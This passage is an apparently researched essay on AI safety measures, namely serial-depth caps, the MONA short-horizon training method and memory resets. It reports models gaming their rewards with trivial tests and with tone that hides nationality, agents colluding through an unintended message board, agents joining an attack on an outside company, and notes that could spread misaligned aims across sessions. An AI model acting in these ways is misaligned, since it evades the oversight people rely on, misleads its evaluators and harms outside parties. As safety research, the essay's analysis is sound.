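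OpenAI's best argument is that looping doesn't hide any text. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige 4.2, which runs 22 layers twice. It does as many steps between tokens as a model with 44 separate layers and can still write out its reasoning. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that a looped model may be slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary one of equal depth, because repeating the same weights restricts what the looped model can compute.

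Sheffield and colleagues calculate that continued scaling of ordinary Transformers would raise depth by about 22% a year, which would double it over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra. By that estimate, a doubling since GPT-4 would also be unremarkable. However, open-weight models have hardly become deeper in that period, and OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues therefore think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

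The critics' best argument is that OpenAI might be able to increase Astra's depth later. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, said Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. An ordinary model can't gain layers after training, but a looped one can repeat its layers more often. Huginn, a research model trained with an average of 32 loops, can run with 64. If two loops made a model as deep as GPT-4, four would reach the limit in Pachocki's statement, and 64 would make it 32 times as deep as GPT-4. Even if OpenAI never turned the dial up, other companies might, as Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project warned.

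However, extra loops may not improve a model enough to justify the added computation. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers gained little from using more than two loops, and larger looped models have tended to use fewer loops than Huginn. Developers are therefore less likely to move quickly to hundreds of loops, although no one has published tests of looping at the scale of a frontier model.

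A factor of two may also be a generous allowance. The forum post cites a rough estimate that increasing a model's layers by 30% doubles the length of the tasks it can do without written reasoning. If that held, doubling the layers would make those tasks about six times as long. The author isn't confident in the estimate and expects loops to help less than separate layers. But Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion after asking experts in circuit complexity, who said that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low.

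### Monitorability fell anyway

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from the model's text what it is doing and why. Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote more, the difference in monitorability mostly disappeared, though in a few tests Astra still didn't mention what had influenced its answer.

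The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of mathematical tasks Astra could complete without writing out its reasoning had increased about tenfold. The institute cautioned that some of the test material might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate.

OpenAI doesn't attribute the drop to the architecture. Its researcher Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper, attributed it to a jump in intelligence. In the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are better at controlling what they write, and improved pretraining lets them do more without written reasoning.

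Raschka agrees that shorter reasoning is a normal result of greater ability, since a better model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. The post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend, so something else must have changed. But that trend is based on few models, and possible contamination weakens some of the evidence for the post's claim. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth playing a significant part in the drop. Outsiders can't determine whether it did without knowing the design of Astra and its predecessors.

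If Pachocki's figure is correct, OpenAI has the better argument about depth itself, because Astra is still much closer to older Transformers than to models that reason entirely in activations. But the figure doesn't show that people can still follow Astra's reasoning, and OpenAI's own tests show that they can follow less of it. If OpenAI is also right about why monitorability fell sharply, a cap on depth wouldn't have prevented the fall, which makes such caps look less useful.

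OpenAI released Astra partly because other tests suggested that it behaved better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI's monitors see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. The company says it won't let monitoring decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, and it has promised more details.

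### Which learning has to go through text

A cap on serial depth limits how many dependent steps a model can take before it has to write something. It does not prevent simple inner learning, because two layers are enough for that.

Suppose an agent is trying to work out how an unfamiliar machine behaves by repeatedly testing and revising a theory, with each revision depending on the last. A recurrent network can carry its conclusions forward in its hidden state, so its chain of unreadable computation grows with every trial. A Transformer of limited depth has to either write its theory down or reconstruct it each time from its record of past trials. Once reconstructing the theory takes more steps than the layers allow, the agent has to put some of what it has learned into text.

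This pressure doesn't apply to learning that only adds up evidence. Summing a million payouts takes 20 rounds of pairwise addition, so a model could estimate an average from a very long history well within any practical cap. Gradual changes in a model's estimates may never appear in its text. Mamba, which is good at this kind of learning, counts as only moderately deep.

People can read a model's input and still not understand what the model has learned from it. The notes that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less cautious were plain text, but nothing in them indicated that the model would also be less cautious on high-stakes tasks.

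The cap restricts models that update some of their weights during a run. Redwood's definition treats those updates as unreadable state, so each one can lengthen the chain. Sheffield and colleagues are most concerned about designs that apply meta-training to these updates. In such designs, an outer loop trains the model to make its own updates useful, which encourages it to store the results of unreadable reasoning in its weights. But updates between runs don't count, so a developer could retrain a model every night on the day's conversations without increasing its measured depth.

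Summaries, notes and messages between agents don't add to serial depth either, provided they are in ordinary text. An agent could learn from thousands of tasks this way without increasing its serial depth. The cap would let people inspect what the agent recorded, but someone would still have to read it and recognize a dangerous lesson.

How much a developer gives up by adopting a cap depends on where they set it. Kahn reports that looping can match a standard model's performance with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a more controlled comparison, in which running half the layers twice saved about 7% to 18% of training computation while computation per token, model size and memory were held roughly equal. A cap that allowed two loops would keep this saving, but developers would give up much more by keeping the cap if models that reason in activations began to outperform those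 that reason in text.

### Computation that a depth cap misses

A shallow system can still do a lot of unreadable work in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a swarm of agents that exchange activations instead of text. A thousand such agents could do a thousand times as much unreadable computation as one agent without a longer serial chain. The researchers therefore suggest also tracking the total computation that a group of models can perform without communicating through text.

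Depth can also make harmless computation look suspicious. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, repeatedly rescales small tables of numbers in each of its 61 layers. By Redwood's count, this adds 12,200 steps, more than the model's other operations combined. Each table contains only 16 numbers, and the process uses no learned weights, so it couldn't contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure and hope to develop one that gives less weight to long chains of operations that each take very little compute.

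The most serious gap is that Redwood's measure doesn't change when a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, either because it becomes garbled or because a developer trains the model to do several written steps in a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a test for hidden meaning, in which someone paraphrases the reasoning and checks whether the model still performs as well. If it does worse, it may have relied on something in the original text that people can't understand, although the paraphrase's unfamiliar wording can also lower performance.

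Paraphrasing can't reveal reasoning that the model never wrote down. A developer who relies on a depth cap would also have to test, after training, which tasks the model can complete without writing anything, because the cap doesn't force the model to write out its reasoning on those tasks.

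## Training on short horizons as a safety measure

A developer can shorten the horizon over which training gives credit, so that the agent has less reason to plan anything harmful. The first steps of a scheme with several steps usually earn no reward by themselves, so an agent trained to value only the reward from its next action gains nothing by taking them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. A multi-step reward hack needs at least two steps that produce the reward only in combination. Such hacks can be hard to catch because an early step can corrupt the evaluation of a later one.

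### Reward now, plus an overseer's judgement

At step *i* of an episode that ends at step *T*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximizes

rᵢ + E[ γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−i)·r_T ]

where *r* is the reward at each step, E is the expected value, and γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops everything in the brackets and adds an approval score *A* instead:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

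An agent can be trained on an overseer's approval of each action. The overseer estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer understands how each step helps. Developers already do something similar when they train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A frozen copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The tests' score counted a tenth as much as the code's. If thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9, and the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones, the model gets a higher total score for writing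 trivial tests.

| What training counts when the model writes tests | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: both steps | 0.09 + 0.60 = 0.69 | 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 |
| MONA: the test-writing step only | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Unlike MONA, ordinary training rewards the model for writing trivial tests. After about 500 training steps in the experiment, the ordinarily trained model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, so a function that returned its input unchanged passed. The MONA model earned less training reward, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

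In the second environment, the model summarized loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

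The ordinarily trained model scored higher than that without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on the applicant's nationality, and to use that tone when making its decision. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

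Penalizing the model for mentioning nationality probably didn't cause the hidden code. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still used tone instead. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then score twice. Here the researchers could lengthen the horizon one step at a time. An agent with a horizon of one step didn't learn to block the camera, and this hack became more common as the horizon grew. When they changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons remained safe. The safe horizon depends on the length of the shortest hack, which a developer usually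 won't know.

MONA also removed the hack from an agent that started out using it every time. This is good evidence that the method changes what training rewards, rather than just keeping the agent from discovering the hack. Another experiment, in which two agents could collude in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't lead to stable collusion either.

### Where the approval comes from

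The method depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. To test what happens otherwise, Farquhar and colleagues gave each loan summary to a frozen model and used the score of that model's decision as the approval. The agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions varied with the tone.

Asking better forecasters has a similar risk. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why it worked.

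Poor approval can also leave an agent unable to do its task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the original result against the DeepMind team's released data, then replaced the perfect overseer with two simple classifiers. One predicted intended behaviour, the other predicted hacking, and the difference between their outputs was the approval.

| Training in Camera Dropbox | Hacked the reward | Did the task as intended |
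|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row looks safe mainly because the agent rarely managed to do anything. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back. The first two rows don't come from a new run, so they aren't an independent replication.

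Even perfect approval doesn't prevent every hack. In a single step, a model can write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It also still has a reason to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, under MONA, an agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It could still carry out a multi-step hack, because the first step might happen to pay off immediately.

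### What MONA leaves untested

None of these experiments measures inner learning. The two language-model environments last only two steps, and the researchers didn't freeze the weights and check whether a model improved over repeated attempts.

There is little reason to expect MONA to prevent such improvement. An agent gets more immediate reward if it uses what it has already seen well, so training still rewards it for learning from its context. MONA does remove the later reward that makes it worthwhile to give up immediate reward to explore, such as by trying a different slot machine. But an overseer who understands the value of exploring can restore the incentive by approving it. Rentschler and Roberts also found that a model kept exploring when training credited each choice only with reward from the same episode.

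Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a related objection from Richard Ngo in 2020, that a model trained myopically could still learn to optimize within its context. They add that a model may pursue hacks its reinforcement learning never encouraged if developers have given it a "character" that favours them. MONA limits one source of long-term aims, but a model can acquire them from other parts of its training.

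### How selection restores a long horizon

Developers often run an outer loop around training, which can bring back the incentives that a short horizon removed. Population-based training, for example, trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly adjusts the copies' settings, such as the learning rate. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this loop could favour long-run effects even when each learner valued only the present step, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

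Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's by 1. A learner that values only the current step's reward should defect every time, even though it then earns −0.5 per step instead of the 0 it would earn by always cooperating. Defection is the right result here because cooperation shows that the learner has responded to a long-run incentive.

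Learners trained without the outer loop nearly always defected, but with population-based training they often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent selection. This happened even when selection took place after every step and used only the latest reward.

Suppose five learners always cooperate and one of them switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so selection replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of the defector. Two steps after the switch, the defectors' own earlier moves reduce their payoffs to −0.5. The cooperators still earn 0, so selection begins to replace the defectors. Selection therefore favors learners whose past moves helped them, even though no learner looks ahead.

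Krueger and colleagues found that a learner can fail the test without any outer loop. They trained agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and set it to ignore future reward. In 10 of 30 runs, the agents mostly cooperated. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to see a reward of 0 after cooperating and −0.5 after defecting, which makes cooperation look better than it is. These failures occurred only with a particular starting point. Otherwise, the agents always learned to defect.

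The proposed fix, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although learners in a population of ten with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The Q-learning agents all passed the test with context swapping.

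Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation, where systems recommended news articles to ten types of user. Each recommendation changed what users liked and whether they came back. Population-based training made the systems more accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because each copy of the environment develops a different audience, so the best recommendations differ between copies.

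The same leak could affect MONA. A developer might train several versions of an agent on one-step rewards, then release the version that does best on long tasks. That choice depends on the long-run outcomes that training left out, so it could favour a version that hacks them. The effect may be small, because choosing once among a few versions is much weaker than repeated selection in a large population. Neither paper tests this combination.

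### A proposal to restrict long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed laws that would bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

Cohen and colleagues argue that agents planning far ahead have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control, and that tests of sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to reveal this incentive. If misbehaving in a test would lead developers to change the agent, a good planner has a reason to behave until the test is over. More testing wouldn't solve that problem, so they want to control whether anyone builds such agents.

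One difficulty is deciding what counts as a long-term planner. An agent trained with MONA learns from one step at a time but may complete long projects, so a rule about training would exempt it, while a rule about behaviour might not. Krueger and colleagues found that selection can favour long-run effects even when each learner's objective covers a single step, which is a problem for rules about training. Regulators could extend such a rule to every process that chooses between models, but developers routinely choose models by their performance on long tasks, so a strict version would cover much of the industry.

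*Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. An inspector could check these sequences in an agent's logs without knowing how it was trained. But the length of a sequence doesn't reliably indicate its risk, since an agent renaming ten thousand files takes many harmless actions, and a short sequence can be part of a longer plan.

It is also hard to say when an agent is "sufficiently capable". The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert takes on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The agent usually works several times faster than a person, so the figure measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how far ahead it plans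 or how long its training episodes were.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that this horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, so a regulator couldn't tell whether the model exceeded a legal limit of, for example, 24 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that its tests couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

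The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that horizons had been doubling every four months. At that rate, new models would reach a limit set at twice the current horizon within about four months.

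In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

Supporters of the proposal can reply that an imprecise limit is better than none, and that controls on resources don't require measuring each model exactly. This is reasonable if the limit is well above what existing products can do. But by 2026, a limit of one working day would probably have covered models already on sale, so the proposal would require withdrawing useful systems as well as preventing future ones.

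### What developers would give up

MONA sacrifices less performance than a ban because it allows agents to do long tasks. In theory, how much it sacrifices depends on the overseer. If the approval accurately reflects how an expert would finish the task from each point, an agent that fully optimizes MONA's objective earns at least as much reward on average as the expert. But it loses the chance to find good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and top players first took for a mistake.

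Training on short horizons would also prevent agents from learning some of what they now learn by trial and error. LaMer's gains came from rewarding each attempt for success on later ones, and MONA would remove that reward unless an overseer could tell which failed attempts were informative.

Overseeing every step also takes a lot of work. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions to complete a programming task. Ordinary training can run one set of tests at the end, while MONA requires a judgement of each action. At a minute each, a person would spend ten hours on a single attempt, so most approvals would have to come from other models, which the agent might learn to fool.

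Reviewing 50 actions at a time would cut the number of judgements to 12. But a hack that fits within those 50 actions would then take only one step, and MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and they expect this to become a tight restriction for highly capable agents.

They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because the risks were still limited and developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer didn't trust the monitor to catch them. As agents take on longer tasks, more of their work could fall under that exception.

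Developers who rely on an overseer's judgement would give up the most in coding and mathematics, where automatic checks have let reinforcement learning produce large gains. They would give up less in work such as choosing a research direction, where success can take months to confirm, because they have no quick result to train on.

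## Erasing memory between sessions

MONA makes long plans less rewarding, but an agent trained that way can still use whatever it remembers. A developer could instead split work into short tasks and return the system to the same starting state after each one, so that it never builds on earlier ones. Writers often credit this proposal to Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher.

### A saved copy for every task

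The popular version of this proposal combines ideas from different texts. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) described AI systems that do bounded tasks with limits on time and money, but didn't mention erasing their memory. A reader suggested in a comment that sessions have a limited length, after which the system clears any short-term data it no longer needs.

The reset itself appeared earlier, in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015). Drexler imagined developers who had self-improving AI, couldn't see inside it and would use it anyway. They would first have the AI produce the smallest system that could still learn (MDL stands for "minimum description length"). Vocabulary, history and plans for the outside world take up space and aren't needed for learning, so compression should remove them. The developers would then teach copies of this system narrow specialities.

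Hubinger and colleagues later warned that a tight size limit can favour a system that works out answers over one that stores them. Drexler wanted a compact learner, so he needed another way to control what it learned while doing tasks. In his "checkpoint/restart" method, developers save the system's state once and start every task from that copy. He noted that this is also good engineering, because a system that doesn't change between tasks behaves consistently and is easier to debug.

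Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that resets also make it harder for AI systems to collude. Suppose one system writes code and another checks it. The checker could overlook a flaw in return for a later favour, but if both start each task from a fixed state, neither will remember the bargain. Drexler also wanted many systems with different knowledge and roles, any of which could expose the others.

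He considered the objection that very capable systems might collude anyway, because each could infer that others like it exist. He replied that they would also infer the existence of systems unlike them, including some whose job is to catch them. This reply is weaker when a developer runs many copies of one model, because the writer and the checker may then be nearly identical.

### What a reset guarantees

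Let θ be the weights, *s*₀ the saved starting state and *x*ₖ everything the system receives during run *k*. With a reset, and leaving aside random sampling, the output of that run is

yₖ = F(θ, s₀, xₖ)

Without one, each run starts from the state that the previous run left behind:

(yₖ, sₖ) = F(θ, sₖ₋₁, xₖ)

If a model keeps its state between sessions, its output can depend on every earlier input. Resetting the state removes that dependence inside the model, and nobody has to understand the state to delete it. A reset also removes a lesson that fits into a single bit, which a cap on state or context can't do.

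Erasing memory between sessions doesn't affect learning within a session. Wang and colleagues cleared the memory of a network trained to play slot machines before every session, and it still learned within 100 pulls which machine was better. Shorter sessions leave less time to learn, but two or three attempts at a task can be enough for an agent to improve.

The guarantee also does not cover where *x*ₖ comes from. When a developer splits a long job into short tasks, each task has to pass information to the next, which can include what the system learned. In the slot-machine problem, all the useful information from 100 pulls fits into two well-chosen tokens, so an agent that wrote them down before each reset could play as well as one that was never reset.

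Drexler allowed one channel of this kind. In his example of an engineering system, a "curator" stores new designs that perform well, and later tasks can look them up. The system therefore accumulates knowledge only about engineering designs. This is a sensible compromise for circuits, which have a standard description and can be tested in a simulator. It is much harder to apply to notes in ordinary language, because no simulator can determine whether "this user doesn't like being asked for confirmation" will make an agent careless next month.

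Drexler didn't claim that these methods would be enough. He warned that developers could combine limited specialists into a system with effectively unlimited abilities.

### Five questions at a time

Microsoft deployed both a length limit and a reset in February 2023, soon after it opened the AI chat in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or outside its intended tone. Some replies were rude, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

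On 17 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. At the end of each session, the user had to clear the context and start again. Microsoft said it did this because very long sessions can confuse the model. It added that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

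Users complained, and within days Microsoft acknowledged that many of them wanted longer chats back. Windows Central reported the first increase in the chat limits, and *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (Huculak, 2023) recorded the next three.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
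| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 27 March | 20 | 200 |

The session limit quadrupled in 38 days, and after 25 days it had already reached the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble. The increases show how much pressure such a cap comes under, though they don't prove that Microsoft accepted the original risk, because it may have improved the model in the meantime. The original limit stopped anyone with a sixth question in order to prevent some strange conversations that most users would never have had.

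Microsoft also said that its internal testing wouldn't typically include such long sessions. The cap therefore kept public use closer to the conditions Microsoft had tested, as a safety limit of this kind should. But we can't tell whether Bing was learning anything in the long sessions. Microsoft described the problem as confusion, and a model can behave worse as its context fills up even if it hasn't acquired a new skill or aim.

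After the first increase, Microsoft added a turn counter so people could see when they would need to start a new topic. A user near the limit could copy the useful parts of the conversation into the next session. That would restore some of what the reset removed, possibly including some of what had confused the model.

### Why memory came back

In 2023, Bing's users wanted longer sessions. Many products now carry information from one session to the next, which was still hypothetical when Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019. Assistants keep memories of earlier conversations, agents write notes for later tasks, and some experimental models update part of their weights as they run.

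The gains from keeping memory are large enough to explain the change. Regular erasure lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score in *EdgeBench*, and the small model that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested did much better when it kept its earlier successful attempts. People who use an assistant every day also don't want to explain their job, family or unfinished project again in every session.

Memory can also help with safety. If someone tells an agent on Monday to leave the customer database alone, a reset erases that instruction before Tuesday. An agent that forgets every session is also easier to misuse, because someone can split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and ask for one per session. If the developer keeps logs that a separate monitor can read but the agent can't, the monitor could spot the split request, but someone would still have to repeat Monday's instruction to the agent.

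Resetting the context doesn't undo updates to the weights. In 2025, Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* distinguished two kinds of update. If people rate a model's answers and developers train it on the ratings, the people decide what to reinforce, so the model has no obvious way to leave itself a message. If developers train it every few days on its own recent conversations and code so that it can recall them, the weights act as a memory. To reset such a system, developers would have to restore an earlier version of the weights and lose everything useful the model had learned since.

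### How one note could reach every session

Redwood Research's main concern is that memory could turn a rare problem into a common one. In its example, a model sometimes realizes that it dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. This usually has little effect, but occasionally the model writes a prominent note about it in a memory that people can't read, and later instances find the note and add to it. Over a long deployment, the dislike could grow into a goal strong enough to motivate the model to act against the developer, for instance by secretly tampering with the training data of future models.

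Suppose 1,000 sessions a day share one memory, and each has a 0.1% chance of writing a harmful note that every later session reads. If nobody removes these notes, the chance that the memory contains at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, after one day and more than 99% after five. Erasing the memory after every session would keep the notes from reaching later sessions, so only the 0.1% of sessions that write one would be affected.

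Models may also be most likely to pass on the harmful notes. A model that cares about long-term influence has a reason to make later instances share its values, whereas one with a passing preference for short sentences doesn't. Redwood Research calls this "memetic spread" because the aims spread between instances as ideas spread between people.

Tests before release would not predict this risk well. A developer could fill the model's memory with invented notes and see how it reacts, but real notes would build up over thousands of sessions, with the model responding in each one to what it had written earlier. Reproducing that history could cost as much as the deployment.

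Seth Herd makes a related argument in the post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, which Redwood Research cites. Herd worries that the values of an agent with memory could drift, or settle into a fixed form that nobody chose. On this view, an agent's effective values depend on its stored conclusions as well as its weights, so two agents with identical weights could have different values.

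Redwood Research called its own scenario speculative and, as of 2025, knew of no clear example of it. Liang and colleagues have since shown that notes from trivial chores can make a model far less cautious. This is strong evidence that memory can change behaviour, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario, because the notes recorded a user's wishes and the model had no aim of its own to spread.

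Several proposed countermeasures are partial resets. Developers could delete memories from time to time, run some instances without memory, or divide one large memory into many small ones. If the 1,000 sessions in the calculation used 100 separate memories, only about one memory would contain a harmful note after the first day. If the developer also wiped all of them every week, the expected share containing a harmful note would never exceed 7%.

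Another option is to let the working model keep its memory and monitor it with a copy that can't read that memory. The copy can't pick up an aim from notes it never reads, but it may miss a bad action because it lacks the context. It also needs more compute, since it can't reuse the working model's computation. Redwood Research thinks that such a monitor, repeated audits, and asking the working model to look for suspicious notes could remove much of the risk with little loss of performance. It doesn't include memory limits among these measures, which fits the *EdgeBench* result.

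Keeping a model's notes in plain text would make them easier to audit, but text may be a less efficient memory than stored activations, and a model could hide a message in ordinary-looking sentences. Memory that nobody can read removes any limit on how much hidden computation a model can build up.

### Memory outside the model

Even a perfect reset erases only what is stored in places the developer knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with many agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service. They used it as a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

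The board served as a shared memory outside the individual agents. About ten hours after one agent set it up, a newly started agent with the same task found it and received a summary of what the first had worked out. The new agent later coordinated hundreds of others. More joined as OpenAI launched further batches over the next few days, and together they did things that METR judged none could have done alone. Starting each agent from a clean state made little difference once it could read what earlier agents had written.

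This is also the closest known case to the spread that Redwood Research described, though there are important differences. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake and were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board was more a source of methods and helpers than of the motive. The agents were trying to pass the evaluation, and METR found no long-term plan. Even so, about 700 agents joined an attack on an outside company, and agents did so despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks.

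Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* says that information should pass between systems only through a few carefully designed channels, a condition missing from his 2019 list of safeguards against collusion. OpenAI's agents found an unintended channel in a service meant for installing software. A developer who relies on resets would therefore have to check every place where one run can write and a later run can read, including caches, logs, shared folders, websites and the people who use the system.

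Some of those places can't be wiped. Redwood Research points out that a shared codebase or a company's chat workspace can serve as long-term memory without anyone setting it up as one. An agent building software leaves its conclusions in the code and comments, and the next agent has to read them to continue the work. The developer can review what agents write there, but the volume quickly becomes a problem. When METR investigated the message board, it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.
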